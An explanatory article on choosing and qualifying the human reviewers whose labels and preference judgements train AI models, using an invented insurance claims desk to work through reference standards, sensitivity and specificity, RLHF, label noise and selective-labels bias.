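# Choosing and Qualifying the People Who Review AI Outputs in Specialised Operational Work

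## How human review becomes training data

Many AI systems learn partly from judgements that people record about cases or about a model's outputs. In specialised operational work, few people can judge whether a patient is fit to leave intensive care, whether a controller should clear an aircraft to climb, or whether a company must give a particular email to the other side in a lawsuit. Those who can are usually busy doing that work, and they sometimes disagree. An organisation that wants to train or test a model on such work has to decide whose judgements to collect and how to check them.

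An operational decision is one that an organisation makes repeatedly in running a service. *The Nature of Operational Decisions*, a trade article on business management, contrasts these with strategic decisions such as a merger. A company makes few strategic decisions and each is worth a lot, while it makes a great many operational decisions and each is worth little. That low value per decision fits a shop better than an intensive care unit, where one wrong discharge can kill. Decisions in both settings are repeated, though, which is why they attract machine learning. A model has thousands of similar cases to learn from, and it will repeat any mistake it has learned thousands of times.

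A reviewer is someone whose labels, corrections, scores or comparisons are used to train or evaluate a model. The word covers both a consultant physician who marks up twenty discharge summaries and a contractor who labels documents all day. An organisation's reviewer pool for a task is everyone it currently allows to review that task's outputs.

### An invented claims desk

The calculations in this and later sections use an invented insurance claims desk that receives 10,000 claims a month. The desk should refer 1,000 of them to the investigation unit because they show signs of fraud or serious misstatement, and settle the other 9,000. The insurer wants a model that recommends "refer" or "settle" for each claim and drafts a short note with the reasons.

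Three groups could review AI outputs for the insurer. Senior investigators know how suspicious claims turn out, but there are few of them, and labelling takes them away from investigations. Ordinary handlers see the full range of claims, including honest ones, and decide every day which to refer. Outside contractors are easy to hire in large numbers and can follow a written guide, but none has worked a claim for this insurer.

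### Who decides what the right answer is

The figure of 1,000 depends on somebody knowing which claims deserve investigation. A reference standard is the answer that counts as correct for a case, together with the procedure that produced it. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, calls this procedure the "truthing process" in its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. The process may rest on a biopsy, another device, a later scan or examination, or clinicians' reading of the images. "Disease present" looks the same in a spreadsheet whichever method was used, but a biopsy is much better evidence than one tired radiologist's reading. When clinicians determine the correct answer, the FDA therefore recommends that the manufacturer report how many took part, their qualifications and experience, the instructions and patient information they were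 given, and how the manufacturer dealt with their inconsistencies.

Even a careful reference standard can be wrong. The FDA gives the example of a patient who is cleared by a first evaluation and is never followed up to confirm the result. The invented desk has the same problem with claims it settled without investigation, because they look honest in the files even if they weren't. This is one of several gaps in recorded decisions.

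Much operational work has no independent test, such as a biopsy, to settle the correct answer. The correct answer is whatever a designated person or body, the authority, judges it to be. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes an example from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a public evaluation of search technology. Eleven teams searched 847,791 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents that answered requests in a mock securities lawsuit. Each of the seven requests had a single "Topic Authority", who played the senior attorney responsible for certifying to the court that the client's response was complete and correct. This person decided which documents were relevant and could consider legal strategy and tactics as well as subject matter. A team could ask for up to ten hours of the Topic Authority's time on each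 request to try to learn how that person thought.

A gold item is a case with a settled reference answer that an organisation uses to test or monitor its reviewers. On the invented desk, a supervisor might take a claim that the investigation unit closed last year with a finding on file, and add it to a reviewer's queue without telling them. If that finding came from one handler's hunch, however, a reviewer who fails the item may be right.

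### Four roles, sometimes one person

The TREC exercise separated several jobs that often fall to one person in an ordinary office. The Topic Authority set the standard by deciding what "relevant" meant. The teams, playing the part of hired document reviewers or a search vendor, sorted the whole collection into relevant and not relevant. Separate assessors each labelled a batch of about 500 sampled documents one by one, with detailed guidelines and access to the Topic Authority. They were surrogate reviewers, people who review in place of the authority. If a team thought an assessor had made a mistake, it could appeal, and the Topic Authority then adjudicated, which means settling the disputed answer.

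Two years later, the Topic Authority also labelled documents for participants. According to the *Overview* of the 2011 track by NIST, the US standards agency, each team could request up to 1,000 labels per topic and then had to rank 685,592 documents by their probability of being relevant. A team could therefore get the best possible labels for up to about 0.15% of the collection. For the rest, it relied on software, with or without its own manual review.

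Some combinations of roles do more harm than others. The FDA recommends that the clinicians who set the correct answers should not also be readers in the main test of a device. Suppose a senior investigator on the invented desk writes the referral rules, answers the gold items and then sits the test. Her score of 98% would measure how consistent she is with herself. TREC avoided this problem because nobody was scoring the Topic Authority, but appeals went to the person who had set the standard, so no one in the exercise could overrule an eccentric reading of a request.

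Skill in one role is weak evidence of skill in another. A handler may make fast, sound decisions but be unable to write a rule that a contractor could follow.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Once there is a reference standard, a reviewer can make two kinds of mistake on a yes-or-no task, missing a positive case or wrongly flagging a negative one, and it is useful to count them separately. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the reviewer marks as positive. On the invented desk, this is the share of the 1,000 claims needing investigation that she refers. Specificity is the share of negative cases that she marks as negative, which here is the share of the 9,000 ordinary claims that she settles. As an example, two invented reviewers, one suspicious by temperament and one trusting, each work through a full month of claims.

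| Invented reviewer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rightly referred | Missed | Wrongly referred | All claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90% | 95% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 94.5% |
| Trusting | 60% | 99% | 600 | 400 | 90 | 95.1% |

The trusting reviewer has higher overall accuracy, although she lets through four times as many claims that needed investigation. Someone who settled every claim without reading it would score 90%. When so few claims need investigation, overall accuracy mostly reflects how a reviewer handles the rest.

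The FDA recommends estimating the two rates from an explicit decision, such as whether to call a patient back, rather than indirectly from a rating scale. For the desk, that means asking reviewers "refer or settle?" even if it also asks them to rate how suspicious the claim looks from one to ten.

Test sets also need care, because they rarely have the same mix of cases as live work. If the suspicious reviewer gets 500 claims of each kind, she will make 450 correct referrals and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of her referrals will be correct. On the live desk, 900 of her 1,350 referrals are correct, or 67%. Her sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, but positive cases are rarer in live work. The FDA warns of this effect, and also that readers who realise a test set is unusually rich in positive cases may change how they read, which would change their sensitivity and specificity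 too.

### Five forms of feedback

The simplest form of training data from human review is the label, a category that a reviewer attaches to a case, such as "refer" for a claim. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms describes labelling as attaching descriptive information to data without changing the data. A label gives the model the answer for one case but not the reasons for it, and it does not distinguish a blatant fraud from a claim that only just warranted referral.

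In a correction, the reviewer changes the output. For example, if a draft note says the claimant has made two earlier claims but the file shows one, the claims handler corrects the number. This shows the model where the fault is and how to fix it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change whose result is better than the original, so a handler who fixes only the worst sentence has made a correction even if the note is still poor. The same paper treats a demonstration, in which a person writes the whole answer without starting from the model's attempt, as generally the best answer that person could want. If trainers treat a hasty correction as a demonstration, they will also train the model on any errors the reviewer left in.

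Scoring against written criteria splits quality into parts. In the World Bank's *Reviewer Feedback System*, experts check a language model's explanations of odd movements in economic statistics. They rate separately whether the movement is really anomalous, whether the model put it in the right category, whether the written explanation fits the data and whether the evidence is appropriate. Each rating can be correct, partially correct, incorrect, unsure or not applicable. The experts also give a separate overall verdict, because a category can be right while the explanation under it misleads. On the same screen they can enter a replacement category, which is a correction, and choose the best model where several have answered, which is a comparison. The record in the documentation has no field for who the reviewer was, and a new entry on the same case overwrites the old one, so an organisation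 that wanted to compare its reviewers would have to add a way to keep each reviewer's entries.

In a comparison, the reviewer sees two outputs and picks the better one. People often find this easier than giving a mark out of ten, but it only ranks the outputs, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is incorrect. Comparisons are nevertheless the most common form of human feedback in training language models. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 141 papers for *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call them a very limited way to give feedback and argue for richer forms. Their argument is especially strong where reviewers are scarce. A senior investigator may be able to identify the faulty sentence and explain what is wrong with it, but a form that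 accepts only "A" or "B" captures very little of that.

The last form is the recorded decision, including the override, where a worker departs from the model's recommendation. Collecting it takes almost no extra effort, because the work already produces it. But the handler who settled a claim against the model's advice was trying to clear a queue, not to teach the model. Metz and colleagues describe a formalism, due to Jeon and others, that treats every kind of feedback as a person choosing one option from a set. This is useful for interpreting an override because it draws attention to which options the worker had. If the investigation unit was full that week, the handler could hardly have referred the claim, but the record shows only the decision to settle.

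### From feedback to a model

Reviewers' labels are used in supervised training. If the model gives "refer" a 30% probability for a claim that the reviewer labelled "refer", the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability a little. It then moves to the next claim, and goes through the whole set many times. According to the FDA glossary, people contribute mainly at the labelling stage and the algorithm then trains by itself, whereas in "human in the loop" learning they keep intervening as the model improves. In both cases the procedure has access only to the label, not to the claimant, so the model learns reviewers' errors too. Corrections can be used in the same way, with the corrected text as the target, or they can be turned into comparisons. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes a tool for collecting several kinds of feedback, notes that the corrected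 version can count as the preferred one of a pair.

Comparisons need an extra step because a model cannot copy a judgement such as "A is better than B". The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, the model drafts two notes on the same claim and a reviewer picks the better one. Many such choices are used to train a reward model, a second model that gives any note a numerical score. The drafting model is then trained to write notes that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

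The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives note A the score $r_A$ and note B the score $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance that a reviewer prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, and the chance climbs towards 100% as A's lead grows. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, so a score of 12 does not by itself mean a good note. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends that developers test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training and check how the resulting system behaves, rather than read its raw scores as absolute measures of worth.

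Training uses the formula in reverse to find scores that make the reviewers' actual choices probable. If 73 out of 100 reviewers prefer A, the gap between A's and B's scores settles near 1. A surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. When the gap is 1, a vote for B changes the scores in proportion to 0.73 and a vote for A in proportion to 0.27, so one careless click on an otherwise clear pair has more effect than one more sensible vote.

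The formula has no term for who made each choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may differ, and Metz and colleagues complain that current methods often leave out such context. On the invented desk, a split of 73 to 27 might mean that note A is slightly better, or that 73 contractors liked its fluent style while 27 investigators noticed that it relies on a policy clause that does not exist. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases, and the drafting model, which is trained to raise its score, will write more notes like A.

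## How reviewers' mistakes change what a model learns

The harm that reviewers' mistakes do to a model depends on how many they make and, often more, on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random errors, such as a claims handler clicking the wrong button on one claim in fifty, do not depend on the features of the case and tend to cancel out over many reviews. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of case, so a model can learn them as a rule. For example, a handler may distrust every handwritten receipt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws the same distinction for people and language models that label text. Random errors make the labels more variable without pushing them in a particular direction, while systematic errors distort them consistently and predictably.

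### Random error and the amount of data

Suppose a reviewer on the invented claims desk gives the wrong label on a fixed share of claims, $e$, whatever the claim looks like. The desk is considering a rule for referring claims, and the rule's true error rate is $R$. The rule will disagree with the reviewer's label in two situations. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability $R(1-e)$, or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability $(1-R)e$. Together these give

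$$\text{disagreement} = e + R(1-2e)$$

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits this result to Angluin and Laird, who studied this kind of noise in 1988. As long as $e$ is below one half, the better of two rules still disagrees less with the faulty labels on average. But the noise multiplies the difference between the rules by $1-2e$, which makes the better one harder to pick out. The table compares a rule that is wrong on 10% of claims with one that is wrong on 20%.

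| Labels flipped | Disagreement, better rule | Disagreement, worse rule | Gap | Data needed, against clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 26% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 26% | 32% | 6 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 34% | 38% | 4 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 42% | 44% | 2 points | 25 times |
| 45% | 46% | 47% | 1 point | 100 times |

The last column is $1/(1-2e)^2$. The square is there because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of cases, so seeing a gap half as wide takes four times as many. Diochnos proves that a learner who picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will succeed if the number of labelled cases, $m$, satisfies

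$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2e)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the learner must stay below, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure and $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules. With 1,000 candidate rules and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives about 13,200 labels when 10% of labels are wrong and 53,000 when 30% are wrong. Laird later proved a tighter bound, so these totals are higher than necessary, but the formula is still a useful guide to how the amount of data needed grows with labelling errors. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) applies the same factor to a pool of workers. If each case goes to a worker picked at random, the pool's average error rate replaces $e$. A pool in which half the reviewers err 10% of the time and half err 30% of the time needs about 2.8 times as much data as a pool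 that makes no errors.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The reviewer must be equally likely to err on every claim, one mistake must not make another more likely, and the labelled claims must resemble those the model will be given. The guarantee on $m$ also requires one of the candidate rules to be exactly right. A uniform error rate is the least realistic of these assumptions. Diochnos describes a looser assumption, known as Massart noise, in which the rate varies because experts find some claims harder than others. Learning is still possible in principle if the rate stays below one half on every claim.

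Random error also distorts test results. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, a perfect model will appear to be wrong 10% of the time. When a model's measured accuracy stops improving at 90%, the remaining errors may be the reviewers'.

### Unequal error rates on the claims desk

Few reviewers make both kinds of mistake equally often. For example, an invented reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 labels a month's 10,000 claims. She refers 800 of the 1,000 that need investigation and 450 of the 9,000 that don't, so 450 of her 1,250 "refer" labels (36%) are wrong. Only 200 of her 8,750 "settle" labels (about 2%) are wrong. Although her overall accuracy is 93.5%, more than a third of the claims the desk would give a model as examples worth investigating don't need investigation.

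This does less damage than it seems if her mistakes are random within each group. Let $q$ be the true chance that a claim with given features needs investigation. She will label it "refer" with probability $0.80q + 0.05(1-q)$, which simplifies to $0.05 + 0.75q$. This probability rises with $q$, so a model trained on her labels can still rank claims correctly from least to most suspicious. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting signals in physics data, makes the general point that when error rates differ between the two classes but not with the features of the case, a model can learn to score cases from faulty labels, and the only difficulty is where to set the cutoff.

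If the desk's model refers any claim with a predicted "refer" probability above 50%, it will refer only claims whose true chance of needing referral is above 60%, because $0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.50$. To refer claims at a true chance of 50%, the desk must lower the cutoff to 42.5%. It can calculate this cutoff only if it has measured the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.

### Why more data does not cure systematic error

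Suppose that all 450 wrong referrals come from one kind of claim. That month the desk received 500 honest claims with a handwritten receipt, and no other claim had one. The reviewer referred 90% of these 500 claims. Her sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are the same as before, and 36% of her "refer" labels are still wrong. But a model trained on her labels can now learn to refer claims with handwritten receipts, none of which needs investigating.

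Ten months of labels would include 5,000 such claims, 4,500 of them marked "refer". The standard error of the 90% figure, a measure of how far chance might have moved it, would fall from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.4. The extra data would only make the wrong answer more certain. Holding back some of her labels as a test set would not expose the problem either, because those labels contain the same mistake and the model would score well on them.

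*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a condition that separates the two situations. Noise is "class-preserving" if, for every kind of case, the most likely label stays the same despite reviewers' mistakes. The condition fails if reviewers mark wolves as dogs more often than as wolves, and it fails for the handwritten receipts in the same way. With more than two possible labels, reviewers can make many mistakes without breaking the condition, as long as the mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong labels. On a five-category task, the right answer then stays the most common one until the error rate reaches 80%.

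Reviewers' mistakes on a rare kind of case can stop a model from learning it, even when their overall error rate is low. Diochnos reproduces a proof by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can tamper with both cases and labels. Suppose two rules differ only on a kind of case that makes up 5% of the total. By tampering with about 4.8% of the training examples, the adversary can make that kind of case appear equally often with each label. The two rules then fit the data equally well, however much data there is. A reviewer can cause the same problem without meaning to. If she guesses on a kind of claim that makes up 5% of the desk's work, half of those labels will be wrong and the model can't learn from them, but her overall error rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

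Comparisons have the same weakness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn biases that come from the condition reviewers are in when they judge. These biases push in one direction, matter more for some prompts than others, and can affect many reviewers who work under the same conditions. Suppose two notes are equally good and fresh reviewers would split 50–50, but tired reviewers favour the longer note and split 60–40. The gap between the notes' scores under the Bradley–Terry formula then moves from 0 to about 0.41. Collecting ten thousand votes from tired reviewers instead of a hundred would estimate that 0.41 more precisely but would not bring it closer to 0. The paper's argument is mostly theoretical, though it cites evidence from supervised learning that a bigger dataset does not reliably prevent a model from amplifying bias.

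A reviewer's accuracy is a poor guide to how their mistakes will affect what a model learns, as a simulation by Yang and Wang (2026) in *Benchmark Illusion* shows. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic raised the risk of side effects, with a true effect of 1.0 on their statistical scale. Three simulated annotators marked which patients had suffered side effects. The first flipped 15% of labels at random, for an accuracy of 85%, which led to an estimated effect of 0.62. The second was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of side effects among patients on the new drug and 1% among the others, which cut the estimate to 0.37 and made the drug look safer than it was. The third was 93.8% accurate, with roughly the opposite bias, and pushed the estimate up to 1.43. Random errors also did real harm, as the third annotator's estimate was only slightly further from the truth than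 the first's. Yang and Wang were estimating a treatment effect rather than training a model, but a model fitted to the second annotator's labels would also be learning from data that made the drug look safer than it was.

### Eleven consultants and eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) examined how differences between real experts carried over into the models trained on their labels. Eleven intensive care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow each labelled the same 60 hourly patient records, drawn at random from a pool of 80,291. Each record gave six values: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen level in the air the patient was breathing, the oxygen saturation of the blood, the average blood pressure and the heart rate. The consultants used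 these values to rate how ill the patient was, from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable).

The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels. They mainly used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and other standard methods gave comparable results. They tested all eleven models on HiRID, a database of intensive care patients in Bern, Switzerland. The test set had 1,300 records from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and 1,300 from the last hour before a patient died there. Only an A counted as correct for the first group and only an E for the second, so B, C and D always counted as wrong.

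The models often disagreed about the same patient. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A version of kappa for more than two raters was lower for patients who were discharged alive (0.174) than for those who died (0.267), even though discharge is the more routine decision.

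The models reproduced each consultant's rating habits on patients in another country. Consultant 2 seldom used the middle of the scale, rating 3.3% of the Glasgow records C and 10% E, while Consultant 8 rated 36.7% of them C and only one record E. On the Swiss patients, the model trained on Consultant 2's labels rated 1.4% C and 11.2% E, and the model trained on Consultant 8's labels rated 12.5% C and 1.5% E. The difference came from how the doctors used the scale rather than from carelessness, since a model could predict both sets of labels well.

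The researchers also combined the consultants' labels by majority vote. A model trained on the vote of all eleven consultants scored 0.254 on F1, a measure of correctness that runs from 0 to 1. Another, trained on the vote of only those consultants whose labels were most "learnable", scored 0.438, better than almost all the models trained on a single consultant's labels. To measure learnability, the researchers trained a model on four fifths of a consultant's labels, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every label had been used for testing. Learnability scores ran from 0.50 to 0.77, and the selective vote included consultants who scored above 0.70. The paper recommends checking learnability before seeking a consensus, so that experts who apply their own rules inconsistently do not weaken the consensus.

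The study does not give enough support for that recommendation. With 60 records, the difference between learnability scores of 0.65 and 0.70 is three labels. All the models also performed poorly, as the researchers acknowledge. When each record has one label, the kind of F1 they used equals the share of records classified correctly. A model that answered "A" for every patient would therefore have scored 0.50 on this test, higher than both votes.

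The scoring may account for some of the gap between the selective and full votes. Because only A and E could be correct, the test favoured models that used the ends of the scale. In a second experiment, the researchers averaged each model's ratings over the patient's last five hours and tried a more lenient rule, which counted a middling average as a prediction of discharge. All the consultants' models did better, and the selective vote finished only slightly ahead of the full one. Learnability also did not consistently predict which individual models would do well on the Swiss data. The correlation between learnability and performance was 0.51 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.64 under strict scoring and −0.51 under lenient scoring, where consultants with more learnable labels tended to have worse models.

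Sylolypavan and colleagues used those weak correlations to argue that there may be no "super expert" whose labels should settle disagreements. But the data were anonymous and they did not know which consultants were senior, so they could not test whether senior doctors' labels made better models. They also had no record of what happened to the Glasgow patients, so they could not independently check the original labels.

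Even in a large study, a reviewer's labels can be easy to learn because they are consistent, yet still be wrong. A model can very easily predict the labels of the reviewer who refers nearly every handwritten receipt. A learnability check could help the desk find reviewers who contradict themselves, but she would score highly on it.

### Reviewers who are reliable on some questions

So far each reviewer has had one error rate, or one for each class. In practice a senior investigator may be excellent at spotting a staged accident and mediocre at judging whether a note quotes the right policy clause. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, built this into the model of human choice behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. They call reviewers "teachers", and give each one a reliability, $\beta$, that depends on the two outputs being compared. Their formula can be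 written as

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A,B)\,(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the true values of the two outputs. A $\beta$ of 1 gives back the Bradley–Terry formula. If A is better by 1, a teacher with a $\beta$ of 3 picks it 95% of the time. At 0.1 the figure is about 52%, and at 0 the teacher is tossing a coin. A training algorithm has the teachers' choices but not their $\beta$ values, and the expertise problem is the problem of choosing which teacher to ask about which comparison.

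The experiments used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated teachers compared short clips of the system's behaviour, and each was most reliable in a different region of the task. PEBBLE, a leading algorithm at the time, learned from their choices. With teachers picked at random, the average final reward over five runs was 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. When the most reliable teacher made each comparison, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The walking result is convincing, but the standard deviations on the pole task were 338 and 334, almost as large as the difference between the averages, so five runs leave a good deal of doubt about that result.

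Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's speciality, for example when the two clips came from different regions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by pairing similar clips. This raised the walking reward a little further, to 950, but cut the pole reward to 580, possibly because similar clips gave the algorithm too little to learn from. A mixed method, which also favoured comparisons on which the reward model was uncertain, reached 939 for walking and 794 for the pole task. An organisation can therefore gain from choosing the questions as well as the reviewer, although the best way to choose them varied with the task.

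These figures are closer to a best case than a forecast. The researchers wrote the $\beta$ functions themselves and let the algorithm use them directly to choose the best teacher. No employer has that information about its staff, and methods that estimate and weight reviewers' reliability rely on much weaker evidence. Real specialities also lack clear boundaries, and the tasks were far simpler than writing or judging a claims note.

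The simulation also left out teachers who hold mistaken beliefs. Its $\beta$ values were never negative, so even the most ignorant teacher picked the better clip at least half the time. The simulation therefore covers an investigator who guesses about policy clauses, but not one who is confidently wrong about them.

### Experiments with faulty feedback

In early experiments on language models, researchers mostly corrupted the preferences at random. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in conversations. A larger reward model stood in for the authority, and the researchers flipped a chosen share of its preferences. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's output beat its output from before this training. Up to a noise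 rate of about 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%.

The steep fall near 50% is roughly what we would expect from the $1-2e$ factor, since little signal is left by then. Gao and colleagues also found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, and concluded that the rate mattered rather than the type. But all three types were random. One flipped preferences with a fixed probability, one made more mistakes on closely matched pairs, and one added random amounts to the scores. None gave the simulated reviewers a shared preference for the wrong thing, so the finding doesn't extend to systematic error.

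More recent work has used reinforcement learning with automatic checks, where a program or a reference answer determines whether an output earns a reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python exercises and scored its programs with unit tests. They added noise at a chosen rate by reversing every test result for a whole batch of attempts at an exercise. At noise rates up to 20%, average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of the level reached with correct results. It was 2 points lower at 30% noise and substantially lower at 40% and above. The confidence intervals were wide, and the interval at 20% noise included a loss of nearly 3 points.

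Here too the average learning signal shrinks by $1-2e$, before other training steps complicate the effect. The researchers drew the noise afresh each time the model returned to an exercise, so errors could easily cancel out. Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments do not model a checker with persistent blind spots. They also replaced the unit tests with AI judges, whose mistakes follow a less simple pattern. The model's best score was 0.900 with correct results, 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.704 with a smaller one. Each judge had only one training run and the two also differed in accuracy, so the pattern of their mistakes may not explain the gap in scores.

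Human mistakes in a real dataset did more damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with the database queries that should answer them. Researchers corrected 372 of the examples (62%), with one proposing each correction, a second checking it, and a third helping to settle conflicts. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. A method designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably help. It assumes that errors are independent of the question, but in this dataset the same question had the same wrong answer every time it came up.

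Zhu and Kang also re-examined earlier reports that models learn well even from labels that are all wrong. In one such dataset, at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. With those removed, training on wrong answers in mathematics did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required format. The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier attempts, and the model earned 149% more reward on them than on correct labels. It already tended to make those mistakes, so it had little to learn from them. An organisation that lets reviewers accept a model's draft labels without much thought risks creating the same kind of data.

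It is hard to say how common such mistakes are in preference data. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran error-detecting software on five public datasets and estimated error rates from 1.4% to 47.8%. The two highest estimates were for human-annotated data, but so was one of the low ones, 3.6%. The software flags labels that look wrong, so the estimates may include reasonable minority opinions and miss errors that reviewers make consistently.

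Filtering out suspect labels can help, even though it leaves fewer to train on. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled preference pairs to train a larger one. Training on only the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident gave an average score of 70.0, compared with 66.7 for all its labels and 65.7 for human labels. The score is "gold reward accuracy", so it depends on how good the reference reward is. A labeller who is confident in a wrong belief would still pass a confidence filter.

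Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a leading filter, built for uniform random errors, on errors that depended on the case. In simulated movement tasks, their artificial teachers made more mistakes when, for example, two clips were very similar. The filter did much worse in some of these settings, and methods without any filter beat it in most of them. In one walking task, however, errors linked to the force of the movements were easier to filter out than random ones. Pan and colleagues' method for errors that vary with the case leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar outputs. It outperformed the alternatives in their tests. On the claims desk, though, it would probably keep the labels on handwritten receipts, because those labels agree with one another.

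Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when faulty grading merely slows learning and when it reverses it. In their analysis a model produces several answers to a question, a grader approves or rejects each one, and training makes answers with above-average grades more likely. The direction of learning depends on Youden's index,

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

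which is the chance that the grader approves a good answer minus the chance that it approves a bad one. If $J$ is above zero, the model improves, and more slowly the smaller $J$ is. At zero it stops improving, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, in which the researchers added errors to the grades, showed the same turning point.

The index may explain why some experiments find noise almost harmless and others find it destructive. Plesner and colleagues' random reversals left $J$ positive on every exercise at rates below 50%. In the BIRD data, a question with a wrong reference answer can have a negative $J$, because the grader rejects correct queries and approves those that match the mistake. The model then learns the right thing on some questions and the wrong thing on others, which an average over all questions hides.

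The same can happen with the desk's draft notes. A reviewer might approve 80% of sound notes and reject 95% of unsound ones, which gives her a $J$ of 0.75. But suppose some of the unsound notes cite a policy clause that doesn't exist, and she approves 90% of those because they seem well argued to her and she has no time to look clauses up. Her $J$ for telling these notes from sound ones is 0.80 − 0.90, or −0.10, so training on her approvals would make invented clauses more common. To find this out before training, the desk would have to measure her approval rate separately for each fault that matters, using notes it already knows contain that fault.

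## When past operational decisions can serve as training labels

An organisation that has run a service for years may hope to use its decision log as training labels instead of recruiting reviewers, but a log usually records decisions without the circumstances in which they were made. The invented claims desk, for example, decides 120,000 times a year whether to refer or settle a claim. Trained handlers made these decisions on real claims, and a model could learn from them without taking an investigator off a case.

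The insurer first needs to know who made each decision, because cases rarely reach staff at random. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examines a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where different kinds of call come in on different days and at different hours. An apparent rule in such a log may be the habit of one person who works a particular shift. The insurer also needs to know what information staff had when they decided. Hotline workers hear the caller, while the county's risk model has only administrative records.

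Policy and workload also affect past decisions. If the insurer told handlers in March to settle every claim under £300, the "settle" labels on small claims after that date don't indicate whether the claims were honest. The same problem arises in weeks when the investigation unit is full and handlers settle claims they would otherwise refer. For most logged decisions, nobody ever learned whether the decision was right.

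### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The decisions an organisation wants to learn from or improve on also determine which outcomes it can observe.

The claims desk learns whether a claim should have been investigated only if it refers the claim. Suppose, for simplicity, that every investigation establishes this. In the month used earlier, the desk refers 1,250 claims, and investigators confirm that 800 needed investigation and clear the other 450. The desk pays the remaining 8,750 claims. Of these, 200 should have been investigated, but nobody at the desk knows which ones or how many there are.

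The insurer could mark every settled claim as honest, but that would mislabel a fifth of the 1,000 claims that needed investigating. That fifth would be the claims handlers find hardest to spot. Or it could train only on the 1,250 claims with known outcomes, but 64% of those needed investigating, compared with 10% of all claims. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' notation, a model trained only on known outcomes estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of an outcome $Y$ given the recorded features $X$ among cases where the decision $D$ let somebody see the outcome. It does not estimate $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance among all cases with those features.

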